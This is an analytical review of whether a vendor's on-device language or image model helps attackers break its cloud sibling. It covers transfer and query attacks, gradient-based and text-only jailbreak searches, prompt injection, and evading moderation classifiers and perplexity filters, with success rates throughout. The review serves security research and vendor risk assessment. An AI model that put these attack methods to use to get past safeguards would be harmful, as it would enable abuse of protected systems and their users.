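# How much a vendor's on-device model helps an attacker who can already query its cloud model

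## The two models, the attacker and the quantity in dispute

Many AI vendors run a large language model in their own data centers and put a smaller one on their customers' phones and laptops. Outsiders can send text to the large one, the *cloud model*, over the internet and read its replies, but they never get its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. The small one runs locally, so it responds quickly, works without a connection and keeps personal data on the device, but its weights are stored on hardware the customer owns. The small model is an *on-device sibling* of the cloud model if the two share weights or training data, or if the vendor trained one to imitate the other's outputs, which is called *distillation*. The chain of such links between two models is their *lineage*.

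The attacker in this dispute targets the vendor's cloud model, which is more capable than the on-device model and which the vendor has trained to refuse certain requests. (Attacking the on-device model for its own sake is a different risk.) Anyone with an account can send inputs to the cloud model, so the attacker doesn't strictly need the phone. But extracting the on-device model from a phone lets them examine its internals for as long as they like. The open question is how much this helps them attack the cloud model, and whether it helps enough that vendors should deliberately make the two models differ.

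Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, raised the problem for image classifiers. In one of their scenarios, a company trains a filter for indecent photographs and runs it on its servers to screen uploads, then ships a compact version to phones to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Anyone with a phone can reverse-engineer the compact version and use it to prepare pictures that the server's filter will let through. Hong and colleagues assume that the attacker gets the weights, because nothing limits what people can do with a device they hold.

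Vendors now build related language models for devices and for the cloud. In June 2026 Apple described a family of two on-device and three server models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters (individual weights), and reported that all of them "shared a common initial foundation" before each specialized. Apple's description leaves open how similar the models still are at the end of training. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can also relate models from different companies. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) quotes an Apple executive as saying that Apple refined its models "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes Gemma 4 as the foundation of Gemini Nano 4, Google's coming on-device model for Android phones. Anyone may download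 the weights of Gemma 4, an open model, so an attacker interested in Nano 4 could make a good start without opening up a phone.

### Two kinds of access

*White-box access* is possession of a model's weights. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to mean full knowledge of a system, including its training data. The weights matter here because anyone who has them can compute *gradients*. A gradient shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change to each number in the input would push the model's output. With a picture classifier, an attacker can use the gradient to work out whether to brighten or darken each pixel to make the answer "cat" less likely.

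Gradients are harder to use on text than on images, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a well-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, gets around this. It uses the gradient to shortlist word-piece substitutions, tests them, keeps the one that makes the wanted reply most likely, and repeats the process. White-box access also exposes the model's internal states, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. The attacker can also run as many trials as the hardware allows, without being observed.

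*Query access* is only the ability to send inputs and read outputs. Some services, as NIST notes, return the probabilities behind a reply or let the user adjust how the model selects words, while others return only text. Similarly, in older work on image classifiers, an attacker who sees only the final label often needs many more queries than one who also sees the confidence scores.

An attacker with the sibling and an account can inspect the sibling completely but can only query the target. The sibling then serves as a *surrogate*, a model the attacker holds and uses as a stand-in for the target. There are two ways to use a surrogate.

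In a *transfer attack*, the attacker prepares an input on the surrogate and sends it unchanged to the target. For example, an attacker might find a string of odd words that makes a downloaded model stop refusing, then paste the same string into a cloud service's chat window, where it sometimes works too. A common explanation, which NIST takes from research on classifiers, is that separately trained models learn overlapping boundaries between kinds of input, so an input on the wrong side of one model's boundary is often on the wrong side of another's.

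A *query attack* instead uses the target's responses to improve step by step. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, ran a version that needs no weights. They gave one language model written instructions to talk another into harmful answers, and the attacking model then carried on a ten-turn conversation by itself, reacting to each reply. Query attacks can also use a surrogate. In the method that Hong and colleagues chose for their experiments, the attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to choose a direction in which to change the picture, then corrects that direction using the target's answers. The sibling could therefore shorten the search even where nothing transfers intact.

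An attacker's usual aim with a language model is a *jailbreak*, an input that makes the model give harmful help it was trained to refuse. Attackers can do this in many ways. The manual methods NIST lists include asking the model to play a character who has no rules, and putting the request into an encoding or an uncommon language that the model understands but that its safety training hardly covered.

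### What the attacker has without the sibling

Three resources are available to any attacker. Attackers can query the cloud model directly, by hand or with another model generating the prompts. They can use open models from other vendors as surrogates for the cloud model or to attack it in conversation. NIST already treats open models as a practical way to prepare transfer attacks on closed systems, because some adversarial strings work across models. Attackers can also copy jailbreaks that other people have used successfully and published, which takes no skill and almost no money, though the vendor can read the same collections and train against them.

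Any estimate of what the sibling contributes has to start from an attacker who already uses all of these. That gives the quantity at issue, the *added attack value*:

V(b) = S(b, with sibling) − S(b, without)

Here b is the attacker's budget: the number of queries, the amount of money and the number of accounts. S is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated judging rule. "Without" means without the sibling but with everything else, and both terms use the same b. An attacker who always spent the budget optimally could never do worse with the sibling than without it, because they could ignore it. A measured V can still be negative, because real attackers and experimenters sometimes spend effort on routes that turn out to be poor.

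A similar idea appears in the debate about releasing model weights openly. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term *marginal risk* for the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same test, under which a model that only reproduces abilities already easy to get elsewhere adds little risk. It also reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. The 2024 paper acknowledges that marginal risk is not a complete rule for deciding on a release, because it leaves out the benefits. V has the same limit, since it leaves out whatever the vendor's customers gain from a good model on the phone.

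V can also be measured by holding success fixed and counting the queries saved. In an invented example, an attacker reaches a 60% success rate after 2,000 queries without the sibling and after 200 with it, so the sibling saves 1,800 queries. The added success may be large at a budget of 200 queries but zero at 2,000, where both attackers may have reached the same 60%. V is therefore a curve over query budgets, and a single figure for it means little without a stated budget. A vendor who closes accounts after a few hundred suspicious queries in effect limits attackers to the low-budget part of the curve.

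### The two security games

Cryptographers often define security as a game between a defender and an adversary, with fixed rules about what each can see. Hong and colleagues do this for the sibling problem, and V is adapted from their definition.

In Game A, the ordinary situation, the defender trains a server model of any size and accuracy and gives the adversary query access. The adversary starts with an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and wins by using queries to turn it into one that the server model misclassifies. The number of queries measures how hard the attack is.

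In Game B the defender also makes a second model that is small, efficient and still accurate, and sends it to the adversary, including its weights. The other rules are unchanged: the adversary has to fool only the server model, and only queries to the server model are counted. Studying the small model adds nothing to the count, so a pure transfer attack has a count of zero.

They then define the *vulnerability increase* as the adversary's probability of success at Game B minus its probability of success at Game A. (They introduce it as a difference in queries, but the formula is a difference in success probabilities.) Their second metric, for cases where the success rates are comparable, is query count, which corresponds to the second form of V. The two measures mostly moved together in their experiments, but they may not always do so.

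The defender only has to keep the on-device model from making the server model easier to attack. It doesn't have to make the server model withstand attack, which a decade of research had failed to achieve without unacceptable trade-offs. The defender can change how it makes the on-device model but not how it trains the server model, on the assumption that no company will accept a worse flagship product for the sake of a phone model.

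As written, Game A gives the adversary query access and lists no other resources. Hong and colleagues also describe a perfect, if "uninteresting", defense, which is to train the small model from scratch with different data, architecture and training setup. They reason that the adversary could have done the same alone, so publishing such a model gives no advantage by definition. This only follows if the adversary in Game A can already train surrogates, which is a fair assumption for a small image classifier. Few attackers can train a language model of the relevant quality. They can download one, but whether it is as good as the sibling is an empirical question, not a matter of definition. V's baseline explicitly includes all the attacker's other resources, so a surrogate the attacker could have had anyway no longer counts in the sibling's favor.

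### Why a weak target leaves little to add

Success cannot exceed 100%, so V(b) is at most 1 − S(b, without). If the other routes already succeed on 97 of 100 requests, the best possible sibling adds three percentage points. Hong and colleagues make the same observation about their games, which they call interesting only if the server model is not trivial to fool from the start.

Real targets lie at both ends of the range. Hagendorff and colleagues tried 70 harmful requests on nine models and counted a success only when the judge models gave the answer the top harm score. DeepSeek-V3 gave such answers to 90% of the requests, and Claude 4 Sonnet to 2.86%, or two of the 70. A further resource could therefore add at most 10 percentage points against DeepSeek-V3 and about 97 against Claude 4 Sonnet.

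Those 97 points are only the most that the sibling could add to the attacker's success rate. A model that resists one sort of attack may well resist attacks developed on its sibling too, and then V is small because both fail. The true maximum is probably below 97 points, because the experiment covered a single kind of query attack on models from 2024 and 2025, and a baseline attacker would also try open surrogates and published jailbreaks. A baseline success rate near 100% would limit the added success, but if reaching that rate takes thousands of queries, the sibling may still save most of them.

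### One hundred requests

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful requests that the cloud model should refuse. Direct queries, open models and public jailbreaks together succeed on 60 of them. Attacks prepared on the on-device sibling succeed on 30, but 25 of those are among the 60. The sibling therefore raises the attacker's success rate by 5 percentage points, not 30.

| | Other routes succeed | Other routes fail | Total |
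|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling route succeeds | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Sibling route fails | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

With every route available, the attacker succeeds on 60 + 30 − 25 = 65 requests, so V is 65 − 60, or 5 points. V would have been 30 if the two sets of successes had not overlapped, and zero if the 60 had included all 30. The tester can't distinguish these cases from the two success rates alone, and so has to record which requests succeeded by which route.

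The amount of overlap is hard to guess in advance. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) measured it for variants of a single attack, with no sibling involved. In this attack, one model keeps rewriting a prompt for another. They ran it with three different sets of instructions, each on the same 100 harmful prompts, against Mistral-7B, a small open model. After three rounds of rewriting, the variants succeeded on 53, 55 and 69 prompts. At least one variant succeeded on 88, so the two weaker variants added 19 prompts to the strongest one's 69.

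The figure of 5 points also assumes that the attacker can pay for the sibling route without spending less on the others. If the sibling route takes money from the other routes, and they then succeed on only 57 requests, the gain could shrink to 2 points. On the other hand, the 25 overlapping requests add nothing to V, but the sibling might save queries on them if an attack prepared on the phone's model works at the first attempt where the other routes needed hundreds.

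### Where the two views part

One view is that a vendor that publishes a sibling gives attackers a better surrogate and should regard the cloud model as insecure. Hong and colleagues hold a strong form of this view, having found that a compact image classifier could cut the number of queries needed by a factor of 10 to 100. The opposing view is that an attacker with an account, a few open models and a list of public jailbreaks can already do nearly everything the sibling would make possible, so V is close to zero.

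Much of the disagreement is about whether attacks transfer better between related models. If attacks prepared on the vendor's on-device model work on its cloud model no more often than attacks prepared on an unrelated model of similar quality, the on-device model is no more useful to an attacker than the many other small models available. Research on classifiers supports both sides. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which transfer depends on how similar the surrogate is to the target. NIST, summarizing a different study, names the two main factors as the target's own weakness and the surrogate's complexity, neither of which depends on whether the models are related.

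Even if lineage helps, the attacker may get an equivalent surrogate elsewhere, and by the zero-advantage argument the on-device model then adds nothing. The surrogate could be another vendor's open model or one the attacker distills from the cloud model's answers. It could also be an open release by the same vendor, as with Gemma 4 and Gemini Nano 4. Most of the exposure would then come from the open release, and the copy on the phone would add little.

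The on-device model's value to an attacker also depends on how hard it is to attack the cloud model through queries alone. Where queries are cheap and unlimited, saving them is worth little, and the on-device model matters only for requests that no number of direct queries would get the cloud model to answer. Vendors can make this harder with rate limits, identity checks, bans, and replies that reveal as little as possible, but these measures also make a model that can be attacked in private more useful.

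## The case that the sibling helps: experiments on image classifiers

Hong and colleagues base their case on the fact that an attacker who has extracted an on-device model can practice on it without limit, and the vendor neither charges for the attempts nor sees them. In their scenario, the vendor supplies this surrogate for the server model "for free". It is also likely to be better than one an outsider could build, because the vendor usually derives it from the server model or trains it on the same data. The vendor can detect the attacker only through queries to the server, and an attacker with a good surrogate needs few of them.

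A vendor can build one model into several services. In their example, Google might run a filter for indecent photographs over both Drive uploads and YouTube videos, so an attacker who learns to get past it can abuse both. An attacker with only an account might have to upload thousands of slightly altered pictures to find one that works, which rate limits and bans make difficult. Neither applies to the copy of the filter on the attacker's phone, so the attacker can adjust a picture there until it passes and then upload only the finished version.

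### How the experiments worked

Hong and colleagues tested 19 pairs of image classifiers. In each pair, one model acted as the server model, and another that needed less computing power acted as the on-device model. They used pictures from two standard collections, CIFAR10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand categories).

The experiments used on-device models made in six ways. Three keep the server model's weights. *Quantization* stores each weight in 8 bits, which cuts the model to a quarter of its size. *Pruning* deletes connections, here about half of them. The *once-for-all* method trains one large network from which a developer can cut smaller working networks without more training. The other three produce a new network. *Distillation* trains it to imitate the server model. The last two train a compact network from scratch on the same data,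 and differ only in whether its design came from an automated search (NASNet) or from people (MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet).

For each pair, the researchers took 1,000 test pictures and tried to make the server model mislabel them. Any wrong label counted as a success. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which keeps the altered picture looking normal to a person.

In the transfer attacks they followed the on-device model's gradient, either in a single step or in ten smaller ones, and sent the result to the server model unchanged. They scored these attacks by a *relative fooling rate*:

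RFR = (A − A_device) / (A − A_server)

A is the server model's accuracy on unaltered pictures, A_device is its accuracy on pictures prepared with the on-device model, and A_server is its accuracy on pictures prepared with the server model's own weights. A rate of 1 means the on-device model is as useful to the attacker as the server model's weights would be, and a rate of 0 means it is useless for transfer.

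The query attack they used, P-RGF, comes from *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019). An attacker who can't compute the target's gradient can still estimate it. They add a faint random pattern u to the picture x, see how far the target's score L moves, repeat this with q different patterns, and average:

g ≈ (1/q) Σ [(L(x + δu_i) − L(x)) / δ] · u_i

L rises as the target gets closer to a mistake, and δ sets how faint the pattern is. The search is hard because a picture can be changed in so many directions. A CIFAR10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers and an ImageNet picture of about 150,000, so most random patterns have almost no effect on L. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) points out that the number of queries needed to estimate a gradient this way grows in proportion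 to the size of the picture. P-RGF draws patterns that lean toward the surrogate's gradient, so it needs far fewer queries when that gradient is roughly right. Hong and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if it had not succeeded within 4,000 queries per picture.

A surrogate can help an attacker even when its gradients only loosely match the target's. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compared eight surrogates against one CIFAR10 classifier. The cosine similarity between their gradients and the target's, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.11 to 0.24. Even so, the surrogates cut the average number of queries from 751, with random directions, to between 48 and 147, and raised the success rate from 82% to at least 96%. Since such loose matches help this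 much, it is harder for the sibling to outperform other surrogates by a wide margin.

### What the choice of baseline does

The table shows Hong and colleagues' results for the query attack on a CIFAR10 classifier that uses ResNet50, a common design. The last two columns are differences between success rates, in percentage points.

| Surrogate the attacker holds | Average queries | Success | Gain over no surrogate | Gain over independent ResNet50 |
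|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% | | |
| ResNet50 trained independently | 864 | 82% | +54 | |
| Quantized copy of the target | 14 | 100% | +72 | +18 |
| Pruned copy of the target | 15 | 100% | +72 | +18 |
| MobileNetV2 trained from scratch | 656 | 87% | +59 | +5 |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 752 | 85% | +57 | +3 |
| SqueezeNet trained from scratch | 1,508 | 67% | +39 | −15 |
| Distilled NASNet | 1,713 | 62% | +34 | −20 |

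Every sibling looks valuable when compared with having no surrogate at all. Even the distilled NASNet, the least helpful sibling, more than doubles the attacker's success rate, and the quantized copy cuts the number of queries by a factor of about 200. Most of the paper's headline figures come from this comparison.

But the baseline for added attack value (V) includes the attacker's other resources, and Hong and colleagues accept that this attacker could have trained a ResNet50 independently. The quantized copy is still far better than that ResNet50, eliminating its 18% failure rate and needing about one-sixtieth of the queries. The distilled ResNet18 is barely better, with a 3-point lead that means little because the independent ResNet50's success rate varied by about 7 points either way. The distilled NASNet is clearly worse, and an attacker who had both would do better to start with the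 independent ResNet50.

The query averages in the table appear to count every failed picture as 4,000 queries, because failures counted that way would account for most of the average in each row. If so, a successful attack took roughly 600 queries with no surrogate, about 180 with either the independent ResNet50 or the distilled ResNet18, and 14 with the quantized copy. The quantized copy's advantage over the independent model in queries per successful attack would then be about 13-fold, which is still large but smaller than the 60-fold advantage in the table's averages.

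A sibling with a negative number in the last column might still be useful, because these experiments gave the attacker one surrogate at a time and surrogates can help in combination. When Lord and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier using only surrogate gradients, the attack succeeded on 38% of pictures with a single large surrogate and on 80% with a set of four others. A distilled NASNet might similarly add a few successes to those from an independent ResNet50.

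In both the table and the transfer attacks, siblings that keep the target's weights help the attacker more than siblings that don't. With ten gradient steps, the relative fooling rate was 1.00 for the quantized and pruned copies, 0.66 for the independent ResNet50, 0.70 for the distilled ResNet18 and 0.40 for the distilled NASNet. On ImageNet, attacks using a quantized copy again needed about 12 queries and never failed, while attacks using the three compact designs trained from scratch succeeded on only 54% to 57% of pictures, compared with 87% for an independent ResNet50. Attacks using the six networks cut from a once-for-all model needed between 22 and 122 queries, compared with 1,388 for an unrelated MobileNetV2.

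Shared starting weights still helped the attacker after a lot of further training. Hong and colleagues took a copy of the CIFAR10 target and trained it for another 200 passes through the data, as many as they use to train such a model from scratch. The query attack then needed about 70 queries, up from 20, and still almost always succeeded. The one-step transfer attack's relative fooling rate fell from 0.82 to 0.54, but the ten-step attack's rate stayed near 1.0. This would matter to a vendor that starts two models from the same weights and then specializes them, although the two models here also kept the same design and task.

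Attacks on phone apps provide some similar evidence from outside the laboratory. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes an attack that identifies the public model an app's developer started from and uses it as the surrogate. Across ten apps, it succeeded more than three times as often as blind attacks. The attack targeted each app's own model, so the result is evidence about shared weights in general, not about using an on-device model to attack a cloud model.

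### How strong the two baselines really were

The attacker with no surrogate did surprisingly badly in these experiments, succeeding on only 28% of pictures. Ma and colleagues ran several attacks without surrogates on four other CIFAR10 classifiers, with the same limit on pixel changes. Random gradient estimation, the method that P-RGF improves on, succeeded on 94% to 99% of pictures. Square Attack, which repaints random square patches and keeps the changes that help, succeeded on at least 99.9%, averaging 126 to 403 queries. Ma and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per picture, but the median successful Square Attack took fewer than 200, so the higher query cap explains little of the difference from 28%. On ImageNet, *Square Attack* (2019) reports no failures against a ResNet50, at 73 queries on average, although it allowed larger pixel changes, up to about 13 on the 255-point scale.

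The target models differ between these papers, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a competent attacker with no surrogate would have succeeded on nearly every picture. If so, no sibling could have raised the success rate much, and its main benefit would be to cut the number of queries from perhaps a few hundred to 14. That could still determine whether an attack succeeds against a vendor that bans accounts quickly.

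An attacker with an unrelated surrogate could also have done better. Lord and colleagues used a simpler attack than P-RGF. It takes a step along the surrogate's gradient, queries the target to check whether the step helped, and tries other directions from the surrogate only if it didn't. With one public model, a ResNet-152, they fooled an ImageNet ResNet50 on 99.85% of pictures, with a median of 4 queries. They defined the permitted change differently, and a median doesn't show how many queries the hardest pictures took. But when an unrelated model brings the typical attack down to 4 queries, a sibling can save very few more. They also cut P-RGF's median from 62 queries to 16 by changing two of its settings. Part of the quantized copy's lead over independent surrogates may therefore be due to an attack that used the independent ones poorly.

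These laboratory tests don't settle the matter against the sibling, because their "independent" surrogates had an advantage that outsiders usually lack. They were trained on the same public image collection as the target, and Hong and colleagues' independent ResNet50 also shared the target's design. An attacker facing a company's private filter would know neither the training images nor the design.

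Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested attacks without those advantages in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They trained surrogates on about 5,000 photographs in ten categories, altered pictures in 180 different ways, and sent them to the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba. Averaged over the attacks that used ResNet surrogates, the services misclassified between 6% and 23% of the object pictures. These averages underestimate what a determined attacker could do, because they include many poor choices of attack and each picture was sent only once, without refinement. The study also tested no siblings. But if ordinary surrogates do this poorly against real services, a sibling built from the vendor's own data or weights has far more room to help than the laboratory comparison suggests.

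Later benchmarks support the idea that a surrogate helps an attacker. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks on image classifiers. The best performers used a surrogate to guide their queries, both when the target returned confidence scores and when it returned only a label. The surrogate did not have to be a sibling of the target. Zheng and colleagues also tested every pairing of 12 classifiers from four families of designs, all trained on the same data. Similarity of design did not reliably predict which attacks would transfer, so a vendor's small model is not a good surrogate merely because it has the same kind of architecture as the large one.

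### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial services that build a cloud model and an on-device model for the same customer. Amazon's SageMaker Edge produced two functionally identical models, although the on-device version used different software libraries and quantization. Both kinds of attack succeeded almost every time, with fewer than 20 queries. This is unsurprising for identical models, but it is useful to know that a vendor's standard tools produced such a pair.

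*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (2026) and *Mind Your Boundaries* (2026) later considered an attacker who extracts the model from one device to attack the same model on other people's devices. The extracted model is identical to the target, so it is a perfect surrogate, as in the SageMaker test.

With Google's AutoML, by contrast, the sibling did not help the query attack. Hong and colleagues used AutoML to train a cloud classifier and an on-device classifier on CIFAR10, then attacked the cloud one. The query attack succeeded on 23% of pictures without a surrogate, 29% to 35% with six unrelated models that they had trained themselves, and 20% with the AutoML sibling, the lowest rate of anything they tried. The sibling did better than the unrelated models in the one-step transfer attack, with a relative fooling rate of 0.14 against 0.03 to 0.05, but this lead disappeared when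 they used ten steps.

Not much can be concluded from the 20%, because several things held the attack back. The on-device model came in TFLite, a format for phones that doesn't support computing gradients. Hong and colleagues assumed that an attacker could recover the weights, and used approximate gradients from a reconstruction of the model. The cloud service accepted only pictures with whole-number pixel values, so rounding could wipe out the small changes the attack depends on. It also returned only the predicted category, without confidence scores. The rounding and the missing scores would hinder any attacker, but the approximate gradients specifically limited how much the sibling could help.

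Getting gradients from TFLite models has since become easier. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, built a tool that converts these models into a form that allows gradients, and it worked on 92.6% of the 244 models they tried. Repeating the AutoML test with true gradients might show that the sibling helps more. So far, the models in one commercial pair were identical and fully open to attack, while in the other pair the sibling gave the query attack no advantage.

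### What does not carry over to language models

The 2022 attacker had to leave the picture looking almost unchanged, which caused much of the difficulty. Someone attempting a jailbreak has no such limit. They can rewrite the whole prompt, spread the request over ten messages or invent a story around it, and the reply is just as harmful. An attacker without a surrogate therefore has many more options in a jailbreak than on CIFAR10.

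P-RGF also depends on a numerical score after every query, so the attacker can tell whether a tiny change helped. A chat service usually returns text, and two refusals in slightly different words reveal little about which prompt came closer to working. A surrogate could be more useful here because it supplies the fine-grained feedback that the target doesn't provide. But the attacker then has fewer chances to correct the surrogate's errors, and those corrections accounted for much of the attack's success in the image experiments.

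The goals also differ. Hong and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, whereas someone attempting a jailbreak wants a specific kind of answer, detailed enough to use. The closest equivalent for images is an attack that must produce a particular wrong label, and surrogates help much less with that. When Ma and colleagues followed the surrogate's gradient without any correction from the target, they fooled four CIFAR10 classifiers on 40% to 82% of pictures if any wrong label counted, and on 15% to 56% if it had to be a chosen label. On a version of the collection with 100 categories, the rates fell from 69% to 84% for any wrong label to 10% to 15% for a chosen one.

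The strongest results in the table come from quantized and pruned copies. A phone can't hold a copy of a very large language model, even at a quarter of its size, so the small language model has to be a different network. It therefore looks more like the distilled ResNet18 or the NASNet, for which the evidence of added value is weak or negative. It may still have inherited some weights from a larger model or been trained on the same examples of what to refuse, but the classifier experiments included nothing comparable to refusal training.

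The 2022 findings apply most directly to *safeguard classifiers*, the separate models many vendors use to screen a language model's inputs or outputs by sorting text or images into allowed and forbidden. If a vendor ran one of these in the cloud and shipped a quantized copy to phones, the situation would be nearly the same as the filter scenario. The attacker could use the phone copy to practice getting past the filter in private, but would still have to get the harmful answer out of the language model.

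## The case that the sibling adds little: direct queries and public jailbreaks

An attacker can learn which inputs make the cloud model give harmful answers by querying it directly, while the on-device sibling shows only what a similar model would do. People and automated attackers can find jailbreaks from replies alone, and published jailbreaks are free. Access to the sibling's weights mainly adds gradients, which have proved much less useful for text than for images.

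Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) make the nearest published form of the argument in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*. They built a query attack that worked where transfer attacks failed, and concluded that defenses relying only on breaking transfer "will not be effective". Making the phone and cloud models differ would be such a defense, but they wrote about language models in general, so applying their conclusion to on-device siblings extends it. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) discuss a defense closer to this one. They cite Hong and colleagues for the idea of making deployed models less similar to open ones, and say it isn't clear whether this would work for language models.

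### What the target's answers are worth

Hayase and colleagues tried to make models output one exact harmful sentence, which is harder than an ordinary jailbreak. Their targets included the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, an open model. These resemble a phone and cloud pair in that the same developers trained both. Attacks built using only one version never worked on the other. When the attacker used the larger version as a surrogate but also checked each step against the smaller one, 39% of attacks on the smaller one succeeded. With the smaller version's own weights, 79% succeeded. Ordinary jailbreaks probably transfer better, because many different answers count as success.

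The surrogate didn't have to be a relative of the target. Against a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hayase and colleagues used Mistral 7B, another company's model with no safety training, to suggest changes. They obtained the exact sentence in 80% of 574 cases after spending at most 10 cents on each, and in 86% after 20 cents. (Their starting prompt alone was enough in 28% of cases.)

Researchers also attacked OpenAI's moderation service, a safeguard classifier, without using a surrogate model. After 2,000 requests, they had a short string of characters that got 99% of new harmful texts past the filter. The filter would have missed about a third of those texts even without the string. A copy of the filter on a phone could have spared the attacker those requests but added almost nothing to the success rate.

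All these attacks need either the probabilities the target assigns to its words or the filter's scores. OpenAI restricted access to its models' probabilities in 2023 and 2024, which made the attack on GPT-3.5 far more expensive. If a chat service returns only text, the attacker needs a method that can learn from text alone.

### Attackers that read only the replies

An attacker can use a language model to revise an attack after the target refuses it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) built a search attack that does this in *The Attacker Moves Second*. One model proposes an attack, a second scores the target's response from 1 to 10, and the first revises the most promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. They used it for *prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user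 didn't ask for.

The table compares this search with a fixed injection text that anyone can copy from AgentDojo, a public benchmark. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection.

| Target, with no added filter | Fixed public text | Search, up to 800 queries | Median queries when the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
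| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

A sibling could not have raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro at 800 queries, though in a typical case it could have saved about a dozen queries. It could have raised the success rate against GPT-5 Mini by at most 25 percentage points. These limits don't carry over directly to jailbreaks, which involve requests the model has been specifically trained to refuse. Vendors have also since replaced both models.

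Nasr and colleagues also tested jailbreaks with an attacking model trained by trial and error against each defense. It succeeded on 98% of requests against one published defense and 100% against another, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12 defenses in the study. In these tests, the attacking model's score depended partly on the target's probabilities, which a text-only service would not provide.

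Skilled people did better still at prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated search succeeded on 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while at least one person succeeded on each. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Participants could also watch the agent's reasoning, which an outsider attacking a real product might not be able to do.

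Most individual attempts failed. In one scenario without defenses, 14.3% of submissions succeeded against Grok 4 but only 0.2% against GPT-5 Mini. A crowd can keep trying despite that many failures, but a lone attacker may lose their account before succeeding.

### Why gradients help less with text

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard gradient attack on language models, normally runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each step, so it takes 256,000 evaluations to write a 20-token suffix for a single request. It needs this many because swapping a token is never a small change, so the gradient often mispredicts which swaps will help.

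Several groups have tested how much the gradient contributes by removing it. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, gave GCG and a simple random search 250,000 evaluations each on Llama 2 7B. GCG succeeded on 45% of requests and the random search on 42%, a difference within the margin of error. The random search's success rate rose to 80% when they improved its scoring and choice of candidates and allowed several final attempts. Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient with random choices in their prompt injection tests, and its success rate on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, rose from about 25% to about 33%.

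Sitawarin and colleagues found a larger benefit from gradients. Their improved version of GCG made Llama 2 7B begin its answer with the sentence the attacker wanted in 94% of cases, compared with 78% without the gradient. Even the version without the gradient beat the original GCG, which reached 56%. They call gradients "only moderately useful" for attacks of this type.

Attacks that use only queries have also beaten GCG on the same targets. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, one language model writes several variants of an attack and another scores the target's responses, and the method drops the weaker variants before the next round. On Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45% of trials and GCG in 24%, and TAP took about 0.6 hours per attack compared with 1.5 for GCG. But TAP's attacking model was GPT-5, which is far more capable than the target. When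 GPT-5 Mini wrote the attacks, the success rate of injections meant to work across many tasks fell from 45% to 11%.

*VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small attacking model using only the target's replies and a judge's scores of them. It beat GCG, an attack that uses the target's weights, on four of six open models, including Orca 2, where it scored 72% to GCG's 46%. One of the four had been trained specifically to withstand GCG, so that win means little. VERA lost on both Llama 2 models, scoring 11% to GCG's 33% on the smaller and 21% to 30% on the larger. Lochab and colleagues attribute these losses to Llama 2's strong safety training. If they are right, weights may be most useful against well-defended models, although GCG had the target's own weights here, not a sibling's.

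GCG's outputs are also easy to detect because they usually contain a run of unrelated words and symbols. A *perplexity filter* rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. When Lochab and colleagues used one to screen prompts to Vicuna 7B, GCG's success rate fell from 66% to 22%. VERA's prompts read like ordinary language, and its success rate fell only from 70% to 59%.

Gradient search seems to work best on small models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The attack succeeded on 63% of harmful requests for the model with half a billion parameters, 40% for the one with a billion, and 4% for the one with 20 billion. The models came from three developers and the search budget was small, so size may not be the only reason for the decline.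 Still, an attacker could probably use GCG fairly easily to find a string that works on a phone's model.

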